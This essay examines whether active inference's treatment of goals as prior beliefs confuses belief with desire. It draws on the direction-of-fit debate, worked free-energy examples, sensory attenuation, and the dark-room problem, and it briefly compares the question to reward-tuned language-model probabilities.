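# Goals as prior beliefs in active inference, and whether this confuses belief with desire

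## Beliefs, desires and predictive agents

Active inference is a theory of how brains, and perhaps all adaptive systems, perceive and act. Its main developer is Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. It grew out of predictive processing, the view that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error of those predictions. When a prediction doesn't match the input, an agent can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A person who predicts a warm room and feels a cold one can conclude that the room is cold or turn on the heating.

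Active inference also treats goals as predictions. The agent assigns a high prior probability to the outcomes it aims for and acts to make them happen. Models of economic choice usually separate how probable an outcome is from how good it is, but Friston and others have often written as if probability were enough. Critics reply that this confuses believing something with wanting it, and they ask why an agent that only reduces prediction error would not settle in a dark, quiet room. A similar question arises for language models, whose outputs are also probabilities and whose training rewards some outputs over others.

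### Explaining action by belief and desire

A woman gets out of bed and turns on the kitchen light because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) explains agency with a similar example. The desire and the belief affect her action in different ways. If she were just as hungry but believed that the fridge was in the garage, she would go there instead. If she had just eaten a large dinner, she would stay in bed, even with the same belief about the fridge.

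The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, turns this everyday pattern into a general thesis. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum state it as three claims: explaining purposeful action takes both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires can motivate anyone. They use "desire" broadly, to cover approval, preference and the judgement that an act is dutiful as well as hunger and thirst. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu adds that a desire and a belief about the means are enough.

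Some philosophers hold that to desire something is just to believe it is good, a view older than active inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a challenge from David Lewis, who argued that this view leads to inconsistency within decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Others have since defended reworked versions of the view. Active inference also treats desires as beliefs of some kind, but it replaces the belief that eating would be good with the belief that one will eat, which is much further from what people ordinarily mean by wanting.

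### Direction of fit

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between belief and desire with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The shopping list and the detective's record may have the same words. But if the list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what the man bought, while if the record doesn't match, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it should change to match the world (a mind-to-world direction of fit). A desire is like the shopping list because the world should change to match it (world-to-mind).

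Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a test. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp give counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred still firmly believes that it will not rain even as black clouds roll in. Sue really wants a football team to win while she roots for it, but she stops rooting for it when it starts losing. Sobel and Copp also suspect that the test is circular, because a perception drives out a belief only if the person already believes that the perception is accurate.

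Fred's case matters for active inference because the theory can represent a goal as a prediction that contrary evidence fails to shift. Fred has such a prediction but does nothing to keep the rain off, so stubbornness alone does not make a prediction a desire. Whatever makes a stubborn prediction goal-like must include its link to action.

An opponent of Hume can also keep both directions of fit while rejecting the division into two kinds of state. As Junker and colleagues point out, such an opponent can say that the same kind of state sometimes changes to fit the world and sometimes leads the agent to change the world to fit it. Proponents of active inference have mostly taken this position.

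### The probabilities

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world cause its observations. Suppose the woman at the fridge wonders whether her flatmate went shopping today. That is the hidden state, s. What she can observe, o, is whether there is milk in the fridge door. Her model gives shopping a probability of 0.6 before she looks, which is the prior. It gives milk a probability of 0.9 if the flatmate shopped and 0.2 if not. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define a generative model in its simplest form as the product of these two parts:

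P(o, s) = P(o|s) P(s)

Adding over both states gives the overall probability of milk, 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. She opens the door and sees milk. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the flatmate shopped rises to its updated value, the posterior, which is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation, −ln P(o). The surprise is about 0.48 for observing milk and would have been 0.97 for observing none. It measures improbability, not a feeling. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name, warns psychologists about this distinction, since people often welcome a pleasant surprise in the everyday sense.

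In a realistic model there are far too many hidden states to add over, so the agent cannot compute its surprise directly. It works with an approximate posterior, Q(s), and adjusts that. The measure of how far Q is from the true posterior is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average under Q of ln[Q(s)/P(s|o)]. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Variational free energy adds this gap to the surprise:

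F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The gap is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprise, and the agent can calculate it. If the woman sees the milk but leaves her estimate at 0.6, the gap is about 0.23 and F is 0.71. If she raises her estimate to 0.87, the gap closes and F drops to 0.48.

With the model fixed, perception can get no lower than that, so the agent has to change what it observes to go further. If her model gives milk a probability of 0.99 and the door is empty, the surprise is about 4.6. She could reduce it to 0.01 by buying milk, or she could lower the 0.99. Which happens depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which sets how much weight the prediction gets relative to the evidence. The arithmetic is the same whether the 0.99 was a confident forecast or a wish for milk.

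In the active inference literature, "belief" means any probability distribution, including the prior over shopping, the posterior, and a distribution over outcomes that the agent is trying to reach. The agent need not be conscious of a belief or able to put it into words. *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a 2018 paper co-authored by Friston, describes "subpersonal" prior beliefs that absorb the value of an outcome. Lundh hesitates at this usage, doubting that a bacterium has beliefs about how likely anything is. Junker and colleagues make what seems the more important point, that a belief in the technical sense has no built-in direction of fit. Its direction depends on what the rest of the system does with it. "Goals are prior beliefs" could therefore be either a remark about notation, which hardly anyone would dispute, or a bold thesis about minds.

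### The claim in dispute

Proponents have often seemed to endorse the bold thesis. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and colleagues argued that an agent could do without value functions, the estimates of future reward on which reinforcement learning relies, because prior expectations already prescribe the path to follow. They treated rewards as just the sensory states that an agent visits often. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* (2012) replaced rewards with "prior beliefs about how the world should unfold", where "should" is normative. In *The anatomy of choice* (2014), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues wrote that "goals become prior beliefs". FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (2015), described desired outcomes as just those an agent believes in advance that it will obtain.

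Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark put the view most plainly in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), a reply to two critics who had pressed the dark-room problem: "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". They kept the two directions of fit but called the direction of any given state "a constant negotiation" that depends on the agent's confidence that it can bring about what it expects. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz. This expectation starts out as a goal, but by the time she discovers that she is not so good at maths and revises it, it is working as a belief.

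They wanted fewer kinds of state because appeals to desire can explain very little, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. The 2012 paper made the same complaint about reward, arguing that if reward is defined as whatever reinforces behaviour, it cannot also explain the behaviour. The complaint is fair for some explanations, but it has less force in the case of the woman and the fridge, because her hunger and her new belief about the garage together predict something she has never done before.

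Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) replied within months in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, probably the clearest short version of the conflation charge. A person reaching for a mug has to register both that her hand is at her side and that she would like it to be on the mug, and one state cannot represent both at once. They add the case of drug users who expect no pleasure from a substance but still feel a strong compulsion to take it, so expectation and wanting seem to be separate states.

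Not all proponents defend the 2020 sentence. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) respond to the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire, arguing that there is no real conflict with everyday belief-desire explanation. Wilson and colleagues go further, saying that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure, with posteriors over hidden states as the beliefs and prior preferences over observations as the desires. Friston is an author of both that paper and the 2020 letter, and it is hard to see how both statements could be true of a single model.

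### Two ways to write a goal

This is partly because the theory has encoded goals in two ways, which Junker and colleagues carefully distinguish. In the older encoding, the goal is an optimistic prior, a prediction of a favourable state that resists revision and so drives action. The hungry woman predicts, with high precision, that she is well fed. Her body signals that she is not, but the prediction does not change, so she removes the error by eating.

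In the newer encoding, her model can be accurate. It might assign a probability of 0.02 to being fed if she stays in bed, while a separate preference distribution, P(o|C), assigns 0.9 to being fed, where C stands for her stored preferences. She then compares policies, which in active inference are sequences of actions, by their expected free energy, a score that combines preferred outcomes with information gain. Because being fed now has two separate probabilities, she can learn that the flat contains no food without wanting food any less.

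Junker and colleagues trace this version to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, but some of its parts are slightly older. *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, from 2014, turned the returns from different final states into a prior distribution over those states and treated it as the agent's goals. The distribution can range over hidden states or over observations, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, remark that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to choose it. The dates do not resolve the disagreement, though, because the letter denying any essential difference appeared five years after the newer encoding. At least some proponents therefore thought the denial still held.

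### The same question about language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model on a large body of text to lower the average surprise, −ln p, of the token that actually follows. At this stage the probabilities are forecasts, and a probability of 0.8 is accurate if the token follows about eight times in ten in such contexts. Developers then usually fine-tune the model with rewards. The model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training shifts probability towards answers that score well, often with a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the model before this stage. Suppose the reference model refuses a request for a poison recipe with probability 0.3, and the tuned model refuses with probability 0.99. The tuned probability is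 no better as a forecast of how human writers continue such a text. It may be a good forecast of what the model itself will write, but it also reflects what the scorers rewarded. Machine learning researchers call the tuned model a policy, here a rule that gives probabilities to actions. The charge that active inference confuses belief with desire raises the same questions about this policy, namely whether its 0.99 is a prediction, a preference or both, and whether anything inside the model keeps the two apart.

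## Goals as predictions that resist revision

Unlike an ordinary prediction, an optimistic prior has to survive the evidence against it and move the body. In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese (2017) explains how this could work with the example of someone reaching for a pencil. Her brain predicts what she would see and feel if her hand were already moving toward the pencil. Many of the predicted feelings are proprioceptive, meaning they come from sensors in the muscles and joints that register the position of her limbs. Her hand is still on the table, so the incoming signals do not match the predictions, and a prediction error arises.

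The brain can remove this error by correcting its estimate that the hand is moving, and it will if it gives the sensory error high precision. If it gives the error low precision, the estimate stays in place and its predictions reach the spinal cord. Motor neurons there compare the predicted signals with the actual ones and contract the muscle in response to the difference, through ordinary reflex arcs. The hand moves until the signals match the prediction.

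In this account, the body moves by fulfilling a prediction, without a separate motor command. Wiese sees this as an advance on an older idea, held by William James in 1890, that thinking of a movement's effects produces the movement. That idea makes it hard to explain how anyone could imagine reaching for a pencil without doing it. Active inference's answer is that when people only imagine or watch a movement, the errors that would trigger their own reflexes have low precision, so the muscles stay inactive.

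### Misjudging one's own temperature

Take an agent that predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and senses 35. If the prediction and the sensory noise both follow bell curves, the estimate with the lowest free energy is the average of the two numbers, weighted by their precisions:

estimate = (prior precision × 37 + sensory precision × 35) / (prior precision + sensory precision)

The agent estimates its temperature at 36.8 when its prediction has a precision of 9 and its senses have a precision of 1. If the precisions are swapped, it estimates 35.2.

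Suppose the agent also has a reflex that makes it shiver in proportion to the gap between its estimate and the sensed temperature. The gap is 1.8 degrees with the stubborn prediction and 0.2 with the yielding one, so the stubborn agent shivers nine times as hard. Once shivering has warmed it to 36 degrees, its estimate is 36.9 and the gap is 0.9. At 37 the gap closes and the shivering stops.

If the agent's senses accurately report a temperature of 35, the gap that drives the shivering equals the agent's error about its own temperature. This error grows as the goal rises. If the predicted temperature goes up to 38 while the sensed temperature stays at 35, the estimate goes up to 37.7. People don't usually work like this. Someone who decides she would like a hotter bath does not come to think the water is hotter.

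*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) describes a simulated agent of this kind, which expects a temperature of 4 but starts where it is 20. When its senses had far more precision than its internal model, the agent estimated the local temperature correctly. With equal precision, its estimate settled between the sensed and expected temperatures. The estimate stayed there until the simulation allowed the agent to move, and the agent then went to where the temperature was 4.

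In that simulation, the rule for action multiplies sensory precision by sensory error. In the body-temperature example, this gives 1 × 1.8 for the stubborn agent and 9 × 0.2 for the yielding one, so both act with the same strength. Lowering sensory precision therefore strengthens action only if the reflex has a strength of its own, as in the shivering example. Proponents assume something like this. Wiese separates the errors that travel up from the spinal cord and revise the brain's estimates from the errors that go out to the muscles. To move, a person has to lower the precision of the ascending errors while the outgoing ones keep enough precision to work the reflex.

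### Sensory attenuation

Neuroscientists call this turning down of bodily signals sensory attenuation. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) write in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that an agent can move only if its predictions override the evidence that it is not moving, but that an agent that ignores such evidence will also fail to notice things that touch or push it.

Some experiments support the idea. Shergill and colleagues, whose work Wiese discusses, asked people to match a force they had just felt. When people pressed directly with a finger, they pressed too hard, as if they felt their own push less. They were more accurate when they produced the force through a joystick and a robot. People with schizophrenia showed less of the bias. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (2013) reproduced the bias in a simulation, then made attenuation fail while raising the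 precision of the agent's prior beliefs so that it could still move. The bias disappeared, but the agent inferred a nonexistent outside force pushing against it.

A rival explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own motor commands and registers predictable sensations more weakly. Blakemore and colleagues found in 1999 that people could tickle themselves better when a robot disturbed or delayed their strokes, which fits this explanation. But in 2015 Van Doorn and colleagues found that the effect went away when people were kept unaware of the disturbances, although the touch was still unpredictable. Wiese concludes that attention, which active inference treats as the setting of precision, matters more than predictability. That is a reasonable reading, but it supports only attenuation, not the further claim that goals are predictions, since a theory with separate desires could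 include attenuation too. The people in the force experiments also still felt their own push, so attenuation makes the senses less sensitive without shutting them off.

The misrepresentation in Wiese's title concerns precision. Whenever a person starts to move, her brain treats her bodily signals as less reliable than they are, and Wiese argues that this error is itself useful, because she could not move if the setting were more accurate. He is less sure whether the estimate that her arm is moving, when it is not, is also a misrepresentation. If that estimate works like a desire, calling it false seems as odd as calling a wish for tea false. If it has no fixed direction of fit, "misrepresentation" may be the right word. Wiese does not settle the question. In the temperature example, the answer seems to depend on what else the agent uses the number for. The estimate of 36.8 works as a belief,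 and a false one, if the agent also relies on it to decide whether it needs a doctor.

### A simulation without rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston and colleagues tested the mechanism on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park high on a hill but is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it first has to reverse up the opposite hill and use the momentum.

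The researchers chose where the car should end up and designed a training environment whose forces would carry it there. They put the agent in this environment for 16 trials with its ability to act switched off. On each trial a random push knocked the car off the target, and the agent observed the path by which the forces brought the car back and learned to expect it. Then the researchers removed the forces they had added, switched action on and switched learning off.

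The agent's model had no term for action. It contained only expectations about how the car would move, and action cancelled any departure from them. The car backed up the opposite hill, gathered speed and reached the target, where it kept applying a small force to avoid sliding back down. When the researchers added a disturbance like a strong wind, the car held its course. Because the agent did not expect any wind, it countered the wind without perceiving it.

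When the researchers gradually lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first moved more cautiously, rocking back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it stopped working against gravity. The researchers compared this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, on the hypothesis that dopamine encodes precision.

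These results show that precise expectations can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without a reward signal inside the agent. They do not explain why an agent would expect good things. The researchers picked the target themselves, and Junker and colleagues object that such simulations assume a beneficial environment for the agent to learn from. Another agent in the original paper expected to follow a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic looping path that had no benefit for it, and it kept itself looping in an environment where all motion would otherwise have died away.

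The decision to switch off learning also matters. In the test environment, the forces that the agent expected were no longer there. It is hard to tell how much evidence of this a learning agent would have received, because successful action hides their absence. But if its actions left some error uncorrected, it could have started to learn how an unaided car moves, and the expectation that drove it up the hill might have faded. The researchers remarked that it would be interesting to see the agent adapt, but they kept learning off.

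### Why act when revising would do?

Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, raised this puzzle in 2013. A system that predicts its hand is on a cup could remove the error by realising that its hand is somewhere else. Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, calls this the action/revision problem. Fixed expectations about its blood sugar might lead an agent to leave a dark room, but Vance points out that most goals are much more flexible and that pursuing them takes constant revision.

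Hohwy suggested that the predictions behind action are counterfactual, because they concern the input that the system would receive if it acted. Vance replies that a counterfactual prediction cannot start a movement. "If I raised my arm, I would feel such and such" can be true while the arm hangs still, so it produces no error for a reflex to remove. The prediction has to be that the arm is up, which is false. But the predictions that perception corrects are false too, and nothing in the content of this one marks it as a prediction to fulfil instead.

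The remaining answer is the usual one, precision. Vance thinks it works for starting a movement but not for steering one. People adjust their movements while making them, and in active inference the same pathways carry the predictions that move a limb and the predictions that track where it is. At any moment, a given level of the pathway can either hold its prediction fixed to move the limb or revise it to track the limb. It could switch rapidly between the two, but then it is unclear where the brain keeps the intended path while the pathway is representing the actual one.

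Vance also points to patients who get no feedback from the muscles in their limbs. In active inference, the instruction to a muscle is the difference between the predicted and the actual feedback. Without any feedback, the whole prediction counts as error, so the same prediction ought to produce a very different movement than it would in a healthy person. Yet Messier and colleagues found in 2003 that one such patient, with his eyes closed, could reach as accurately as healthy people when he moved fast. He made much larger errors at slow and natural speeds. The patient may have learned to issue different predictions. That would weaken the objection, but it would not obviously explain why speed mattered so much.

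Vance proposes keeping prediction in perception but using separate motor commands for movement, as in optimal feedback control, a leading theory of movement outside predictive processing. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what will happen. The brain can then aim at one path while estimating that the hand is on another.

### One state in two roles

Yon and colleagues use the same difficulty to argue against merging belief and desire. They describe precision as zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could change it. Strictly, only the relative influence of the prediction and the evidence on the estimate is zero-sum. The agent in the temperature example could set both precisions to 9, but its estimate would then be 36, which is neither its goal nor its actual temperature. A prediction held firmly enough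 to work as a desire therefore cannot also work as a belief that follows the evidence.

Their main evidence is visually guided reaching. When something unexpectedly disturbs a person's reach, she can correct it before her hand arrives, so the conflict in their mug example lasts for the whole movement. This is the strongest part of their case, because what she aims for and what she perceives both concern the position of her hand.

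The clinical evidence is less direct. Yon and colleagues discuss joyless drug use, and add that expectations about how pleasant a drug will be and expectations about one's own future actions depend on separate mechanisms. They also cite obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Both cases are a problem for anyone who thinks that wanting something means expecting to enjoy it or expecting it to work. But a defender of active inference can describe each case with two compatible predictions, such as "I will wash my hands" and "washing will change nothing". The defender still has to explain why a prediction of one's own behaviour should feel like an urge, since a recovering addict can expect to relapse and dread it.

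Yon and colleagues accept that the mechanism elegantly explains how the spinal cord turns predictions into movement, and that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires. They object to the claim that no level distinguishes them. They also suggest that newer models, with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions, could restore the distinction, although in 2020 they thought that nobody had yet done this.

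### Clark's single construct

Andy Clark, who signed the 2020 letter denying any essential difference between desires and beliefs, accepts that one construct serves as both and describes desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction". According to Junker and colleagues' summary of a paper he published that year, a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. On this account, the brain predicts that it is already in the desired state, and the relative precision of that prediction determines how strongly it motivates the person.

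The different time-scales keep many ordinary desires from conflicting with beliefs about the present. In Clark's example of wanting to go to the cinema, a person can predict at six o'clock that she will be there at eight while correctly believing that she is now on her sofa. Neither has to distort the other, because they concern different times. But a prediction about eight o'clock produces no error at six. To work back from it to getting up now, she has to compare possible actions as well as hold a prediction that resists revision. Time-scales also do little to prevent the conflict when she reaches for a mug, because the prediction that drives her reflexes is about where her hand is now.

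Junker and colleagues ask what sets the precision of predictions, because a brain has to make the right ones resist revision at the right moments. If the explanation is that a person gives more precision to whatever she wants more, then it still relies on desire. They also describe a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay, where two predictions have equal precision and nothing favours either. This objection seems weaker, since random noise in the brain would presumably break the tie, and a donkey with two equally strong desires would be just as stuck. Junker and colleagues answer that noise removes the tie without explaining how an agent could choose despite it. Their point about people who act against their strongest desire is better. If the most precise prediction always wins, and the only sign of its precision is that it won, then the theory cannot account for someone who wants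 one thing more but does another.

### Krupnik's hierarchy

In response to such worries, Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, proposes that feelings set precision. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the related idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions and, according to Krupnik, also give affect a central role. Krupnik places "raw desire", a conscious expectation of feeling better, at the top of a hierarchy, with affective charge below it. Affective charge rises when the agent is getting rid of prediction errors faster and falls when it is slowing down. A higher charge makes the agent more confident in a policy and so more likely to carry it out. On this view, a desire for sweets is fundamentally an expectation about oneself, and a confident policy of going to get some helps fulfil it.

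The account also covers what Krupnik calls deferred action, which the agent may or may not end up taking. Bacteria cannot defer action because signals from their receptors pass straight to the machinery that moves them, but a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the food. Krupnik thinks this delay gives feelings time to shape how confident an animal is in each policy.

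Krupnik uses deferral to answer Yon and colleagues about compulsions. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder predict clean hands, and each wash brings brief relief, which makes the policy of washing more precise. They also attenuate too strongly the sense that their hands are dirty, so they start washing before they have fully considered doing nothing. Over time the washing becomes a habit. Krupnik concludes that patients do, in a sense, desire their compulsions, even though they don't enjoy them. This plausibly explains how an urge could outlast any belief in its usefulness. But Krupnik also writes that the habit persists despite the patient's conscious desire to control it, so even this account needs two motives that can conflict.

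Krupnik's account of reaching gives up more than seems necessary. Krupnik argues that because movement requires attenuation, people cannot be conscious of a movement's sensations while making it, and that awareness would make the movement jerky. The force-matching experiments suggest otherwise, since people still felt the pressure they were applying. Even if corrections to a reach are unconscious, some part of the brain has to receive the information that the hand has gone off course. Krupnik knows of no explicit simulation of deferred action, so it is hard to say whether the hierarchy would handle such cases.

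Krupnik's reply also needs more than stubborn predictions, because it uses expected free energy, which belongs to the newer encoding with its separate preferences. In the older encoding, the problem about reaching remains. A single estimate of the hand's position cannot both stay fixed to drive the reflex and track the hand to correct its movement. Clark could add separate estimates at different levels of the brain, one for the aim and one for the hand, and still call both predictions. They would then be the same kind of state in two different roles, which is a weaker claim than that goals and beliefs do not essentially differ.

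## The dark-room problem and the answers to it

A prediction that is hard to revise can make an agent move, whatever the prediction is about. In the mountain-car study, one agent circled endlessly just because it expected to. An agent could also expect darkness and silence, and that expectation would be unusually easy to fulfil.

Suppose an agent acts only to reduce its prediction error. In a dark, silent, empty room, its eyes and ears receive unchanging input, which it can predict almost perfectly. It would make more errors anywhere else, so it should find such a room and stay there until it dies. People and other animals don't do this, which suggests that something besides prediction error motivates them.

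Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to a 1992 remark by David Mumford, who compared a brain that predicts the world perfectly to nirvana and did not mean it as an objection. Sun and Firestone revived the problem in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They point out that hunger easily explains why a person would leave the room, but that it is hard to explain why reducing prediction error would make her leave.

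An answer to the dark-room problem must do more than explain why the agent leaves the room. *A nice surprise?* (Clark 2017) describes three traps. In the death trap, the agent starves in the dark. In the boredom trap, it survives but seeks out only what it already expects. In the "merely modest exploration trap", it explores only as much as is useful, whereas people value novelty, play and art for their own sake. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims 2017) quotes examples of the boredom trap from Gershman and Daw. A wolf that eats deer only to stay in its ancestors' usual state would not eat more if deer suddenly became plentiful. By the same reasoning, a woman who has always been poor would turn down a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be an improbable state for her.

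### Surprise depends on the model

Friston's answer is that most agents would find the dark room very surprising. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the argument as a dialogue. Friston plays a physicist, Clark a philosopher, and Chris Thornton, from the informatics department at the University of Sussex, an information theorist. Friston distinguishes the entropy of the sensory input, H(s), from its average surprise under the agent's model, H(s|m). If f(s) is how often each input actually occurs, the two quantities are:

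H(s) = −Σ f(s) ln f(s)

H(s|m) = −Σ f(s) ln P(s|m)

Information theorists usually call H(s|m) a cross-entropy. A dark room has a low H(s) whoever is in it, but its H(s|m) depends on what the occupant expects.

Suppose a woman is in a room that is dark 99% of the time. Under a model of the room alone, darkness has a probability of 0.99, so its surprise is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the woman has a model of her whole waking life, in which darkness has a probability of 0.02 and a surprise of about 3.9. The average surprise in the room is only 0.06 under the room's model, H(s), but 3.87 under hers, H(s|m). Light has a surprise of 0.02 under her model, so she can reduce her surprise by going outside. Friston compares her to a football fan who arrives at an empty stadium, which is a simple scene but not what the fan expected. Animals that evolved in caves have models in which darkness is likely,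 so they stay in the dark.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, conclude that the problem is just a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Suppose the woman's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 and divides the rest equally among 49 kinds of lit scene. Each lit scene then also has a probability of 0.02, so it is as surprising as darkness, and going outside does not reduce her surprise. A varied life spreads probability over many scenes in this way, so the answer works better for things like body temperature, where probability can be concentrated in a narrow range.

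She might also get used to the room. If her probability of 0.02 comes from 100 remembered days, two of them dark, then another 100 days, all dark, would raise it to 102/200, or 0.51, and her surprise would fall to 0.67. After 1,000 dark days, the probability would be 0.91 and the surprise 0.09. Schwartenbeck and colleagues prevent this drift by fixing the prior over goal states so that sensory input cannot change it. They describe the goal as the state that the agent "believes it will (desires to) attain", and by adding "desires to" they come close to conceding the critics' point.

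### Circular or absurd

In the dialogue by Friston, Thornton and Clark, Thornton argues that surprise reduction cannot explain how an agent comes to have a suitable model. His example is a person who goes to a football match, sees the players running around the edge of the pitch and concludes that it is an athletics meeting. The person has reduced their surprise, but only as measured by the model they arrived with. Thornton says this leaves theorists with a dilemma. If they may give an agent any model they like, they can avoid the dark room, but their hypothesis is then true by definition. If they give it no model and just count how often each input occurs, the agent should block its senses or head for the nearest dark room.

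Thornton illustrates the first half of the dilemma with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium, all of which are reducing surprise. Each has a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One calculates probabilities from light and solid objects, finds the blob rather unlikely and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects fine texture and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The last understands the world roughly as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

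Clark replies that designers could not choose freely among these models if the robots had to survive, since selection would favour the ones that measured surprise usefully. But selection compares the robots in a particular niche over a particular length of time, and he does not see how the theory fixes either. Friston answers that one model has the lowest average free energy in any given environment, so the theory picks out a unique best inhabitant. Clark objects that many creatures share a wood, each adapted in its own way. Friston suggests ranking them by the entropy of their sensory states over time. It is hard to see how this would work for an owl and a beetle, because their scores would depend on how finely their senses divide up the world, which is close to Thornton's original complaint.

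Friston accepts part of the charge of circularity in defending the free energy principle, his wider claim that living things persist by keeping their free energy low. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and compares this deliberate tautology to the one in natural selection, where the animals that survive are the fit ones. He argues that the principle is more than a tautology because it shows that adaptive agents must perceive. Klein agrees that they must, but considers the point uncontroversial.

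Klein also thinks the comparison with natural selection fails. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, so existing is not the same as being well adapted, and the principle includes very little about reproduction. According to Sims, Klein's more basic complaint is that a tautology can give us reason to believe something but cannot explain why it happens. Sims notes in the principle's defence that natural selection also seems partly true by definition, and almost nobody denies that it describes a real causal process. Klein concludes that the principle might escape the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. He finds the proposals about how brains implement it either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute.

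### Predicting hunger

Defenders often reply that a person who stays in the dark room will soon be hungry, thirsty and lonely. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?* makes this reply and adds that the theory concerns average error over the long run. People do not expect to be in such states for long, so staying would eventually increase their error. Klein answers, in a line Sun and Firestone quote, that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". A person lying in the dark can easily predict that her hunger will get worse and that she will then die.

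Suppose the woman in the dark room gives hunger a probability of 0.95 after ten hours without food. Her surprise when she gets hungry is then only 0.05. Hunger surprises her much more if she also predicts, with a probability of 0.98, that she will be well fed whatever she does. Only the first prediction is a good forecast for someone in her position, but the second has to control her behaviour for hunger to make her leave the room.

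Clark takes this worry seriously. He doubts that people predict a steady supply of food, or that its absence surprises them halfway through a famine. He also cites a 1981 proof that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors. He answers that the brain predicts signals from the gut and the blood as well as sights and sounds, and that structures beneath the cortex help set the precision of each prediction error. Saying that someone "expects" food is then just shorthand for all this activity.

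This is a plausible account of how hunger changes what a person notices and does. But Clark describes the high-precision signals as the biologically valuable ones, so the weighting already reflects what is good for the animal. The aim of reducing error does not explain why the weighting should do this.

### Predicting that one will leave

Agents can also make predictions about themselves. Friston argued in 2013 that a dark room is surprising because people do not expect to be in one. If someone predicts that she does not linger in dark rooms, staying creates a prediction error, which she can remove by leaving. Sun and Firestone agree that this explains why she leaves, but they worry that the same kind of explanation could explain anything.

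They compare it with an argument from the 1950s about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained human behaviour by reinforcement, in which rewards make the behaviour that earned them more likely. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is around, play music in private and imitate the sounds of cars, usually without any reward. Skinner said that people reinforce themselves in these cases. Chomsky replied that this was either false, because talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or true of every possible action and therefore empty.

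Sun and Firestone argue that people may not actually predict how long they will stay in rooms. But if the theory can assume such predictions without evidence, it can also say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds, so no behaviour could count against it.

Making the predictions unrevisable leads to another difficulty. Someone who cannot revise the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" would drink even after learning that the water is unsafe or that it is a day of fasting. Theorists could add exceptions, but nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast, and with enough exceptions the prediction only describes what she does.

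The analogy with Skinner is good, but it does not show that self-predictions must be empty. They would have content if researchers could measure or change them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Predicting good things

Van de Cruys and colleagues offer some evidence of this sort in their reply. In their example of an optimistic prior, a person keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which leads her to look for food. The optimism is "controlled" because excessive expectations soon lead to disappointment, which lowers her confidence in later predictions.

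The best example Van de Cruys and colleagues give is the placebo response. People who confidently expect pain relief show changes as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters change how confident they are. These experiments show that an expectation can act on the body. But people in pain want relief as well as expecting it, so the experiments cannot show that the expectation replaces the wanting. Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that clinical depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation. But a person who had lost many of her desires might also be less motivated, whether or not her beliefs had become more accurate.

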